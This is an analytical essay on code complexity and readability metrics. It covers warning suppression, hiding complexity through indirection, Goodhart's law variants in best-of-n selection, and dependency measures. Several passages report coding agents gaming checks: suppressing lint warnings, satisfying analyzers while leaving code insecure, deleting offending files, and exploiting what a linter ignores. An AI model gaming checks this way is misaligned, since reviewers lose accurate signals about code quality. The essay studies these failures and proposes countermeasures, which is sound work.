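Human programmers suppress warnings too, often with good reason. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects, or 1.1 per thousand lines. Of these, 447 silenced warnings about complexity, which works out to about one per 15,000 lines. Fourteen of the projects had no suppressions, and one had 3,200.

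Hu and colleagues examined ten projects more closely and found that 50.8% of the suppressions no longer had any effect, for example because someone had fixed the problem and left the comment behind. Such leftovers clutter the code and can hide new problems. The researchers also found 59 suppressions that had come to hide at least 184 additional warnings in total as the code changed.

Studies disagree about why people suppress warnings. Hu and colleagues found that false alarms were a common reason in Python code, along with misunderstood messages and local coding conventions. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas and Panourgia, 2023) examined 1,425 Java projects and found that false alarms accounted for only a minor share of suppressions, while many suppressions added technical debt. The two studies covered different analyzers. The Java projects used tools that look for likely bugs, whereas over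 a third of the Python suppressions concerned conventions such as naming.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for coding agents, so it is unclear whether agents suppress warnings more often than people do. A useful study would have to separate the suppressions an agent adds only to pass a check from those that some systems add by design. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent cannot resolve a type error without changing the program's behaviour, it inserts a suppression comment and either marks a bug for human review or explains why the code is valid. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) classifies each SonarQube warning as real or false, then fixes the real ones and suppresses the false ones. Its prompt discourages suppressions that cover a whole method or class, since these may also hide warnings in code added later.

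A related problem occurs in security, where an agent can satisfy the analyzer by changing the code and still leave the program insecure. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, gave three models analyzer warnings to act on. On 73 Python tasks chosen to trigger warnings, this guidance significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. When the researchers assessed the programs with a separate security judge, which they had validated against human annotations, they found a significant gain in only 2 comparisons.

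The study had so few tasks that it could have missed moderate gains in the other ten comparisons. Some of the benefit was clearly real, since one form of guidance raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. But a team that looked only at the warnings would have overestimated the benefit.

Lunghi and colleagues also found that models followed the analyzer when it was wrong. Another benchmark required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, and an analyzer rule flagged the setting that allowed this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions were to put the task first. A readability rule could plausibly have the same effect on code that breaks it for a good reason, such as a long *switch* that lists every message type in one place. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), a study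 of project rules, found that agents sometimes delete the offending file. Kadam, reviewing the wider literature, also reports fixes that satisfied the analyzer but not human reviewers.

Teams can make it harder for an agent to suppress lint warnings. Dan Abramov describes a lint rule that reports any attempt to suppress certain other rules, and recalls that a similar one at Facebook was really useful. thai-lint requires a written justification at the top of the file, which the agent is told not to add without a human reviewer's permission. Either measure would stop an agent from quietly silencing the warning about too many branches, but the agent could still clear it by moving half the branches into a function named handle_remaining_cases.

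## The case against: moving complexity into indirection, configuration and metaprogramming

Moving half the branches of fee(order) into a helper leaves all four decisions in the Python source, so a team that adds up the complexity of every function still counts them. Other rewrites remove decisions from the count by storing them as data or by deferring the choice of which code to execute until the program runs. Programmers call this indirection, meaning that the code reaches a behaviour through an intermediate step, such as a lookup table, a configuration file or an object whose type is known only at run time.

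Complexity metrics miss these decisions because they count only the branches written in the source. In McCabe's graph, a function call is a straight-line statement, whatever the called function does. An assignment that puts a thousand prices into a dictionary is also a straight-line statement.

Cognitive complexity deliberately leaves out calls. *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), the metric's specification, argues that a method condenses several statements into "a single, evocatively named call", so the metric adds nothing for it. A class that contains only simple methods for setting and reading values can have a cyclomatic complexity of 3 and a cognitive complexity of 0. Campbell wanted a high total for a class to mean a lot of logic, not just a lot of methods. As a side effect, an extra function adds nothing to the score even if its name is uninformative. Recursion is an exception,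 since the metric adds a point for each method in a cycle of methods that call one another.

### Rules in a configuration file

The delivery charges can move into a file called fees.yaml, with one rule per line.

```yaml
- {country: US, over_kg: 20, fee: 30}
- {country: US, express: true, fee: 20}
- {country: US, fee: 10}
- {over_kg: 20, fee: 60}
- {fee: 40}
```

A short loop then reads the rules and returns the charge from the first one that matches.

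```python
RULES = yaml.safe_load(open("fees.yaml"))

def matches(rule, order):
    return (rule.get("country", order.country) == order.country
            and rule.get("express", order.express) == order.express
            and order.weight_kg > rule.get("over_kg", -1))

def fee(order):                     # cyclomatic  cognitive
    for rule in RULES:              #     +1         +1
        if matches(rule, order):    #     +1         +2
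            return rule["fee"]
```

The loop has two decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3, however many rules the file contains. In tools that count Boolean operators, such as Radon, `matches` also scores 3. With only five rules, the total is 6, one more than for the original function. The saving appears only as more rules are added, because each would have added at least one decision to the original.

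To work out the charge for the 25 kg express parcel to Ohio, the reader first has to find fees.yaml, then learn from `matches` that a rule applies when all its conditions hold and that a missing condition matches anything. All five rules fit the parcel by that test, with charges from 10 to 60. The reader can learn only from the loop that the first match wins and the charge is 30.

In the original function, *elif* made it clear that the order of the rules mattered, but in the file the order looks incidental. Sorting the list from the lowest fee to the highest would charge every US order 10 and every other order 40, without changing any complexity score. Deleting the last rule would make fee(order) return nothing for a light parcel to France, whereas every path through the original function returned a number.

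The file format adds its own parsing rules. Python's usual YAML reader reads an unquoted NO as "false", so a rule that begins `country: NO` never matches, and parcels to Norway are still charged the general rate.

The table also has merits, since all the charges fit on five lines and a person who doesn't program can change a price. A "first match wins" comment at the top of the file would give readers most of the information they lack, but a complexity limit gives an agent no reason to write it.

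### Branches in other forms

Most languages offer several more ways to choose between behaviours without writing a branch. With dynamic dispatch, the program calls one of several methods with the same name, depending on the object's type at run time.

```python
class HeavyUsOrder(Order):
    def fee(self):
        return 30

class ExpressUsOrder(Order):
    def fee(self):
        return 20
```

Giving each of the five charges its own class produces five methods with a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and the call `order.fee()` adds no decisions. To price the Ohio parcel, the reader has to find the code that created the order and check that it tests for weight before it tests for express delivery. The decisions have moved to that code, where a tool still counts them if they are written as *if* statements, but not if the code looks the class up in a table.

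Class hierarchies lengthen the search because a class without its own `fee` method inherits one from a parent or grandparent. A message bus can lengthen it further because the sender does not name the receivers. Some standard refactorings add such layers. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a list of refactorings to apply to Python classes, including turning a complex method into its own class and reaching a field only through accessor methods.

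Higher-order functions take other functions as inputs or return them as results. They can reduce the whole calculation to one line.

```python
fee = first_fee(heavy_us, express_us, any_us, heavy, anything)
```

Here `fee` holds a function that `first_fee` built, so a tool that lists complexity function by function may have no entry for it. The order of the five names now determines the price of the Ohio parcel. The reader also has to find out how `first_fee` recognises that a rule does not apply. If it uses Python's ordinary truth test, it treats a rule that returns 0 for free delivery as one that does not apply, and the customer pays the next matching rule's fee.

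A decorator is a function that wraps another function and can run code before it, after it or instead of it.

```python
@heavy_rate(us=30, other=60)
@express_rate(us=20)
def fee(order):
    return 10 if order.country == "US" else 40
```

The function itself has a cyclomatic complexity of 2. Each decorator either returns its own charge or passes the order to the function it wraps. Python applies the lower decorator first, so the upper one ends up outermost and receives the order first. Swapping the two lines would therefore cut the charge for the Ohio parcel from 30 to 20. A tool counts the branches inside `heavy_rate` once, at its definition, even if the decorator changes the behaviour of fifty functions. According to SonarQube TV's summary of a talk on cognitive complexity, that metric makes an exception for Python decorators, one of several adjustments meant to keep scores fair across languages.

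Reflection lets a program look up its own functions, classes or fields by name while it runs.

```python
def fee(order):
    name = f"{order.country}_{order.size}_fee".lower()
    return getattr(rates, name)(order)
```

The cyclomatic complexity is 1. For a heavy US order, the program calls `us_heavy_fee`, but a text search for that name finds only the definition. A programmer or an agent could easily conclude that nothing uses the function and delete it. The reader has to work out every value that `order.country` and `order.size` can take and put the function names together by hand.

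Reflection is also hard for analyzers that do much more than count branches. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) concludes that existing static analysis tools either ignore reflection or handle it partially and ineffectively. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017) found in *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection* that several of the difficult patterns, including proxy objects created at run time, are widespread in real Java code.

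Finally, a build step can write the code.

```make
fees_generated.py: fees.yaml fees.template
	python generate.py fees.yaml fees.template > fees_generated.py
```

The generated function might contain two hundred branches, but teams often exclude such files from analysis because nobody edits them by hand. This is reasonable as long as nobody needs to read them either. A programmer investigating a wrong charge can find the error in the generated file, but has to correct it in the data, the template or the generator, because the next build overwrites any changes to the generated file.

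### Information hiding

A strong defence of indirection predates all of these metrics. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

The conventional design has one module for each step (input, shifting, alphabetizing and output) and a master module that runs them in turn. The modules share tables in memory, so they must all follow the same storage format. In the second design, each module hides one decision from the others. Only the line-storage module deals with how the program stores characters, and every other module gets them through calls such as CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r.

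Parnas then listed five decisions that were likely to change and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Design by steps | Design by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | One module | One module |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | Shifter, alphabetizer, output | Shifter |
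| Alphabetizing everything at once | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

The second design needs many more calls, which Parnas expected to make it slower unless a tool inserted the routines into the code that used them. But a programmer can change its storage format by working in one module, and can understand its output module without studying the others, while the first design requires learning something about the other steps. Parnas called this last point "my subjective judgment". The rest of the argument is reasoning about changes, supported by the second design's successful use in a class project, but no experiment compared readers of the two designs.

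The fee table only partly meets Parnas's standard. Delivery charges are likely to change, and the table keeps them out of the Python code. But the rule for choosing among several matching lines is in the loop, and everyone who edits the file has to know it. Parnas advised keeping a data structure in the same module as the procedures that read and modify it. He also called it a design error to have specified the order of the shifts in his own shifting module, because this gave the other modules more information than they needed.

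A loader could remove the dependence on order by rejecting any file in which two rules match the same parcel. The rules would get longer, since the express rule would have to exclude heavy parcels, but readers could then understand the file without reading the loop.

The value of indirection therefore depends on whether it hides a decision that might change. If the shop revises its charges every month, the table may save work. If the charges have not changed in years, and an agent built the table only because the function had reached a complexity limit, it saves no such work.

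### Counting the places to open

A reviewer can check this by choosing a question about the code before looking at the rewrite, then counting the places they must open to answer it in the old and new versions. A place can be a function, a class or a data file. The counts for finding the price of the Ohio parcel are as follows.

| Version | Highest cyclomatic complexity | Places to open |
|---|---|---|
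| One function | 5 | 1 |
| Split by country | 3 | 2 |
| Rule table | 3 | 3 |

The test sometimes favours the version with more indirection. If the checkout page, the invoice and the refund form each have their own copy of the delivery rules, a programmer has to change the US express charge in three places. Moving the rules into one shared function reduces that to one. A reviewer should therefore ask at least one question about changing the code as well as one about reading it.

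Deciding what a reader "must open" also takes judgement. A reader who trusts `is_business_day(date)` doesn't need to look inside, so the helper adds nothing to the count. A reviewer who is unsure can ask a colleague to answer the question and watch which files they open. The count would also be a poor target, since an agent could reduce it to 1 by merging everything into one 800-line function.

### Experiments on scattered code

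Splitting logic across several places makes code harder to understand, partly because some readers don't open the other places. For *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) filmed six professional programmers thinking aloud as they added a feature to a Fortran program of 15 routines and about 300 lines. The program managed a small personnel database, and the new feature had to restore a deleted record. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

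The researchers were interested in what they called delocalized plans, techniques whose code is scattered across a program. In one case, the routine for deleting a record added 1 to a counter of changes. A programmer using it as a model for the restore routine wondered aloud whether restoring also counted as a change, guessed that it did, and copied the line. But the main routine used the counter at the end of a session to decide whether to rewrite the database file. Restoring a record undoes a change, so the new routine should have subtracted 1. His version would rewrite the file more often than necessary.

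Another line in the delete routine set a record pointer to zero so that a search routine elsewhere wouldn't reuse it in the next command. Four of the six programmers reacted visibly to the line. One was so confused that he traced the data through the program until he found the reason. A more experienced programmer came up with a plausible but wrong explanation from the documentation, and his restore feature then made the program search the database unnecessarily.

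Some participants said the program had better documentation than most. The documentation described what each variable contained but not what the program used it for, and Letovsky and Soloway recommend recording both. They think programmers are most likely to trust a guess when it is plausible, seems unimportant and would take effort to check. Indirection makes guesses harder to check. However, the study had six participants and no version of the program that kept the same logic together, so it explains how such errors happen but doesn't measure how much scattering adds to them.

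*Refactoring for Novices in Java* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that makes the missing comparison, on very small programs. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 Java novices as they worked out the output of eight programs. Each program had two equivalent versions, one with all the logic in the main method and one with part of it in a separate, meaningfully named method. Every participant saw four programs in each version.

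The separate method helped in some tasks and hurt in others. In two tasks it cut the time participants spent on the affected lines by 70% to 78.8%. In three others it raised that time by about 108% to 167% and increased backward eye movements there by 100% to 200%. Extraction worked well for calculating a factorial or finding the highest grade, but badly for the area of a square, where the new method contained only `return side * side`. Participants kept looking back and forth between the call and the method even though the name described exactly what it did.

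Part of the increase may be an artefact, since the extracted version presumably has more affected lines to look at. Novices reading a dozen lines also differ from professionals in a large codebase, who often have to trust a name. Still, a rewrite that barely changes cyclomatic complexity per function had large effects in both directions. da Costa and colleagues also surveyed 58 other novices, many of whom preferred the extracted versions as more readable and reusable, but those preferences did not always match how participants in the experiment performed.

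The best evidence on whole designs comes from an experiment with a simulated coffee machine. In *Evaluating the effect of a delegated versus centralized control style*, Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004) had 99 professional consultants, hired for a day, and 59 students each make several changes to one of two Java versions of the machine. Arisholm's *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design* describes both versions. In the centralized one, a single class holds the prices and recipes and operates the dispensers. In the delegated one, that class passes the order to a product, and the product's recipe operates the dispensers.

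Two well-known writers on object-oriented design favoured the delegated style. One of them, Rebecca Wirfs-Brock, said it "feels like object design at its best". Senior consultants worked faster with it, but undergraduates and junior consultants had serious problems understanding it and did far better with the centralized version. On average across all participants, the delegated version took more time and led to more defects.

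Arisholm suggests that novices understand code by tracing it step by step in their heads, which is harder when each step is in a different class. In related experiments, extensive design diagrams and working in pairs both made the delegated version easier to work with, especially for novices.

Neither design was meant to lower a score, and none of the three studies tested configuration files or reflection, so the drawbacks of the fee table remain an inference. The effect of the coffee machine's design depended mainly on the experience of the person changing it, which no metric computed from source code alone can account for. An experienced reviewer who finds an agent's layers of classes easy to follow should therefore be careful about approving them on behalf of junior colleagues.

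## Four ways a readability score and clarity come apart

A helper function that doesn't make the code clearer can end up in a program for several reasons. A ranker may have picked the program from sixteen candidates because short functions often go with clear code. A developer may have asked for short functions in the prompt, or an agent may have split a function to get under a complexity limit. The helper could look the same in each case, but the team would need a different remedy because the score failed for a different reason.

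In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their setup, a regulator wants to raise a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts anything for which M reaches a threshold, much like a quality gate. For code, G is clarity, defined as how well readers would do on comprehension checks, and M is a readability score. If lower scores are better, as with complexity, M is the negated score.

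### Regressional Goodhart

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as the goal plus a random error,

M = G + N

where N follows a normal distribution. A program with a high score is probably clearer than average, but its error has probably flattered it too. So its clarity will tend to be less exceptional than its score.

If G is also normal and N is independent of it, the expected clarity of a program with score m lies on a straight line,

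E[G | M = m] = mean of G + b (m − mean of M)

The slope b is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the noise is independent of clarity, that covariance is simply the variance of G, and

b = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If noise and clarity have equal variance, b is one half, so a program that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points clearer than the average program.

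*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the correlation between score and clarity as r = 1/√(1 + e²), where e² is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the goal. The slope b is therefore r². If score and clarity are each measured in their own standard deviations, the slope becomes r, so a program that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected clarity r × z standard deviations above average.

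For the winner in best-of-n sampling, if the candidates are independent draws, this gives

expected gain in clarity = r × E(n)

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for such values, which for the maximum reduces to

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

with φ the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. A table from the University of Washington lists the results. The last column below multiplies them by an r of 0.25, which is only an illustration, since the true value depends on the metric and on how researchers measure comprehension.

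| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected clarity at r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.52 |

Selecting by a weak score still helps. The highest-scoring of sixteen candidates is, on average, 0.44 standard deviations clearer than the mean, although about one winner in three will be less clear than the mean. Someone who took the score at face value would expect four times the gain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

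The reassuring part of this result depends on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. With normally distributed noise, they find only a very weak version. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A readability score could have errors like that if a module occasionally gets a perfect result because all its logic is in a file that the analyzer skips. A large enough sample will contain such a module, and it will get the highest score.

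Noise can also vary more among bad candidates than among good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-n improves at first and eventually fails if the scores of wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread.

The same could happen with clear and obscure programs. Suppose clear programs score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and obscure ones score 50 with a standard deviation of 10, because some are visibly tangled and others look tidy but have logic that is hard to follow. With four of each, the highest-scoring clear program has an expected score of about 65 and the highest-scoring obscure one about 60. With 27 of each, both expected scores are about 70. As the number of each grows further, the top scorer is increasingly likely to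 be obscure.

### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range where people observed the relation between metric and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen. In what they call model insufficiency, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the metric captures only the part that was visible in the original data. Function length is a plausible case. Suppose that understanding a 600-line module takes

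L + 400/L

minutes, where L is the length of each function. The first term stands for the work of reading inside a long function and the second for the work of following calls between functions. The numbers are invented, but most programmers would recognise both kinds of work.

| Lines per function | Functions | Minutes to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 104 |
| 50 | 12 | 58 |
| 30 | 20 | 43 |
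| 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 200 | 136 |

If shortening functions makes code easier to understand only down to about 20 lines, a team whose functions all have between 30 and 100 lines would find that shorter is better, and could reasonably adopt length as its score. An optimizer that minimizes length would then replace six long functions with two hundred three-line ones, which take longer to understand. More data from the team's existing code would not have revealed the turning point, because none of its functions were as short as 20 lines.

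The maintainability index carries a similar risk. Oman and Hagemeister fitted it to Hewlett-Packard systems written before the index existed, so nobody could have written them to improve their scores on it.

In a change of regime, the relation between the score and clarity is different at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. An ordinary hand-written module whose functions all have a cyclomatic complexity of 1 usually does something simple. But a generator under strong pressure to reduce complexity may get the same score by putting all the rules in fees.yaml.

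Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to explain most of the cases in their experiments where true quality fell as the score rose. In their example, if longer answers were always better in a learned scorer's training data, the scorer may keep rating answers higher as they get longer, without limit. A readability model trained on short snippets could likewise keep rating code higher as comments or blank lines are added.

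### Causal Goodhart

People who take care over their code tend to write helpful comments, keep functions short, and write clear code. Comments and clarity therefore go together partly because both come from care, which adding comments afterwards does not supply.

Suppose a company has 100 modules, 50 written by careful programmers and 50 by hurried ones. 80% of the careful programmers' modules are clear, and 80% have docstrings. Only 30% of the hurried programmers' modules are clear, and 20% have docstrings.

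| | With docstrings | Without docstrings |
|---|---|---|
| Careful modules | 40 | 10 |
| Hurried modules | 10 | 40 |
| Clear modules | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

In a codebase of 100 modules, 50 have docstrings. A reviewer who picks one of those 50 gets a clear module 70% of the time, compared with 55% for a random pick from the whole codebase. If a developer then asks a model to add docstrings that only restate the code to the other 50, every module has docstrings, but still only 55 are clear, and having a docstring no longer helps the reviewer choose.

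Causal Goodhart therefore requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds according to where in the causal structure the regulator acts:

- Acting on the shared cause can help. A manager who gives everyone more time should get clearer code. But once everybody is careful, docstrings no longer separate careful work from hurried work, and the remaining correlation is weaker.
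- Acting on an intermediate step may leave the goal untouched. If good design leads to short functions, and short functions lead to a good score, an agent that cuts up functions mechanically raises the score without improving the design.
- Manipulating the metric bypasses everything else. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades. Suppressing a linter warning has the same effect on an issue count.

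A ranker that only selects among existing programs avoids this error, but the shared cause can still make its score a poor guide to clarity. In the example, 80% of careful modules are clear whether or not they have docstrings. Candidates from one model and one prompt may similarly differ little in anything that corresponds to care. A correlation measured across many human programmers could then mostly disappear, and r in the best-of-n formula would be close to zero.

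### Adversarial Goodhart

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Sometimes the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and exploits it. For example, a contractor who knows that a client keeps the modules with the lowest complexity scores can cut corners in configuration files, which the client's tool doesn't measure. The client then tends to choose the modules where the contractor cut corners.

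In other cases the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their model, the agent finds a factor that affects the metric but was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. The amount of logic in configuration files could be such a factor. If a team's programmers hardly ever put pricing rules in YAML, a complexity score that ignores YAML misses little of their work, but rewarding a generator for low complexity encourages it to put the rules there.

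Selection can favor code that exploits a scorer's blind spots even if the code generator doesn't intend to exploit them. Gao and colleagues reserve the adversarial category for a model that actively manipulates its score, and thought the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to do so. In *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, Wayne gives an example of the same effect without intent. By one account, peahens choose mates by their plumage because it indicates fitness, and over generations the plumage becomes showier at the expense of fitness. As Wayne acknowledges, biologists still dispute what the peacock's tail is for, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that case.

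Best-of-n sampling can also select programs that exploit the readability metric, even without any intent to deceive. Suppose 5% of a model's programs contain a trick that guarantees the top score. The chance that at least one of n candidates contains the trick is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% for four candidates and 56% for sixteen. The ranker will then choose a candidate with the trick. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this effect because each reward makes the trick more common in later programs.

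Intent still affects how quickly the problem appears. A blind search finds only tricks that the generator already produces occasionally. An agent that can read the linter's configuration and work out what the linter ignores could use a trick on its first attempt, even if no earlier program contained it.

### Where the boundaries are disputed

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to the Garrabrant essay that preceded the 2018 paper, argues that regressional Goodhart is not really Goodhart's law. If taller basketball players are better on average, even among very tall players, then selecting for height does not make it a worse measure. The straight line for expected clarity supports this view, since its slope is the same for high and low scores. But if the correlation is 0.25 overall, it is only about 0.13 among the top quarter of programs, because their scores are closer together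 while most of the noise remains. Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, consider the regressional variant the most fundamental, because no inexact metric can avoid it.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart are also hard to distinguish. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that independent noise alone can produce harmful results if its tail is thick enough, even with no change of regime. If a readability score stops tracking clarity at its extremes, that failure alone doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

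Gao and colleagues regard causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. In their example, informative answers are both longer and better, so a scorer learns to favour length, and selecting for a high score yields long answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this regressional or extremal, because nobody intervened. Their distinction between selection and intervention is useful for code because it separates using a ranker to pick heavily commented programs from prompting a generator to add more comments.

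The adversarial category attracts the most criticism. The response to Garrabrant's essay argues that this category is too broad and that it refers to agents, while the other categories are mainly statistical. Manheim replied that failures among several agents are really single-agent failures that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) divides these multi-agent failures into five types, including input spoofing and accidental steering. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes a different way to classify the causes of Goodhart problems.

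### Matching remedies to variants

When the problem is noise, a less noisy score helps. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with clarity, picking the best-scoring of four candidates gives an expected gain in clarity of 0.51 standard deviations, about as much as picking from 32 candidates with a correlation of 0.25. A team could in theory reach 0.5 by averaging five scores that each have a correlation of 0.25 with clarity and equally large but independent errors, because averaging reduces the variance of the noise from 15 times that of clarity to 3 times. Averaging real readability metrics would help less, because function length, Halstead volume and the maintainability index all respond largely to size and so will often be wrong about the same programs.

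*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, using Bayes' rule. In the normal model, this means multiplying the winner's score by r. This removes the overestimate of the winner's clarity, but it doesn't change which candidate wins if all the scores are equally noisy.

Averaging several readability scores doesn't solve the extremal problem if they all improve as functions shrink to three lines. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n sampling, cites earlier work in which combining several learned scorers reduced exploitation of their errors but did not eliminate it.

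A team could counter extremal Goodhart by limiting how far it optimizes the metric. Its ranker could give no extra credit for a cyclomatic complexity below 10, or reject modules whose functions average fewer than five lines. The team could also generate fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality in best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n, the number of candidates, grows. A team could therefore look for the best n by testing the selected code on readers at a few values of n.

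Yano and colleagues propose a method for stopping early that needs no such tests. It fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. With readability scores, that curve could instead belong to programs that exploit the metric.

Limits lower expected clarity when noise is the only problem. A team that cuts its candidates from sixteen to four loses 0.18 standard deviations of expected clarity if the score and clarity correlate at r = 0.25. Limits also don't prevent the causal problem, because a module in which 15% of the lines are comments looks ordinary even if the comments are uninformative.

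To check for causal Goodhart, the team needs to test the intervention itself. It could add docstrings to a random half of its undocumented modules and see whether readers understand those better. Da Costa and colleagues' experiment with novices did something similar for method extraction by comparing two versions of the same programs. But the result applies only to the kind of change readers saw. Even if docstrings written by a careful engineer helped, a team that then rewarded docstrings in general could still get unhelpful ones like "Calculate the other fee."

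The usual defense against an adversarial optimizer is to hide the measure. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists secrecy alongside randomization, diversification and post hoc specification, in which the regulator chooses the measure only afterwards. A team might give an agent a complexity limit and then ask readers a few questions that the agent never sees.

A readability measure can improve without the code becoming clearer, even when the measure is hidden from the model. If the visible score is complexity and the hidden one is function length, splitting functions improves both. A hidden measure can also be as noisy as a visible one, and a team that keeps rejecting candidates until one passes is selecting on that noise, even if the model never learns what the measure is. An analyzer loop can't use a hidden measure because it works by showing the model the report.

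## The case for judging dependency structure instead

Splitting fee(order) into three functions improved most of its scores. But if all three functions stay in one file, that file still depends on the same other files, and the same files still depend on it. Advocates of judging dependency structure want reviewers to look at these relations between files, classes and modules. They argue that readers of a large system usually get stuck because they need to know about several functions in different places to understand or change one, and seldom because a single function is hard to read.

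They also think dependencies are harder to fake than the shape of a function. An agent can split any function in two, but if the checkout page needs a delivery charge, some other code has to supply it. The weak point in this argument is that an agent can keep a dependency while removing the import, call or other trace in the source that tools need to detect it.

### Coupling and cohesion

The best-known measures for classes come from *A metrics suite for object oriented design* (Chidamber and Kemerer, 1992). One of them, coupling between objects (CBO), counts the other classes a class is coupled to. Two classes are coupled if a method of one uses a method or field of the other. If a Checkout class calls Fees and Invoice, and a WebPage class calls Checkout, then Checkout has a CBO of 3. Tools that count only outgoing uses would report 2.

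CBO gives every coupling the same weight, so calling one method of Fees adds 1 to a class's score, and so does overwriting all of Fees's fields. *Chidamber and Kemerer's metrics suite* (Hitz, 1996) uses CBO to illustrate the problems with metrics that lack a sound empirical basis. For CBO, that basis would be some agreement on which of two classes is more coupled.

Lack of cohesion in methods, or LCOM, concerns the inside of a class. In the version that SDSU's *CS 696*, a set of university course notes, presents, a tool compares every pair of methods and computes

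LCOM = |P| − |Q| if |P| > |Q|, and 0 otherwise

where P is the set of pairs that share no fields and Q the set of pairs that share at least one. Suppose a Customer class has two methods that use only the address and two that use only the email. Of the six pairs, two share a field and four don't, so LCOM is 2. Splitting the class into an address class and an email class brings both to 0, and here the split makes sense because the two halves had nothing to do with each other. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (2025), a benchmark of whether models recognise poor design, produces its incohesive classes by doing the reverse. It moves groups of methods from unrelated classes into one.

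### Following dependencies through a system

A module's fan-in is the number of modules that use it, and its fan-out is the number it uses. Instability combines them. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, give it as

I = Ce / (Ca + Ce)

where Ce is the outgoing and Ca the incoming coupling. A module of shipping rates that nine modules use and that uses one other has an instability of 0.1. A report page that uses four modules and that nothing uses has an instability of 1. The high value is not a fault in itself, since a programmer can change the report page without breaking anything else. Trouble starts when the rates module depends on the report page, because nine modules then rest on something that people expect to change freely.

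In a dependency cycle, modules depend on each other in a loop, so nobody can fully understand one of them without understanding the rest. Measures based only on a module's immediate neighbours can miss even large cycles.

Propagation cost takes indirect dependencies into account. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, mapped the dependencies in open-source and proprietary programs, and Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, explain the measure as the fraction of a system that a change to a randomly chosen component could affect. For N modules,

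propagation cost = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N²

where r is the number of modules that a module reaches by following its dependencies, including itself.

Suppose module A uses B, and B uses C. In the table, a 1 means that the module in the row reaches the module in the column.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the nine cells contain a 1, so the propagation cost is 6/9, or 0.67. If C also imports A, every module reaches every other and the propagation cost rises to 1, although no module has a fan-in or fan-out above 1.

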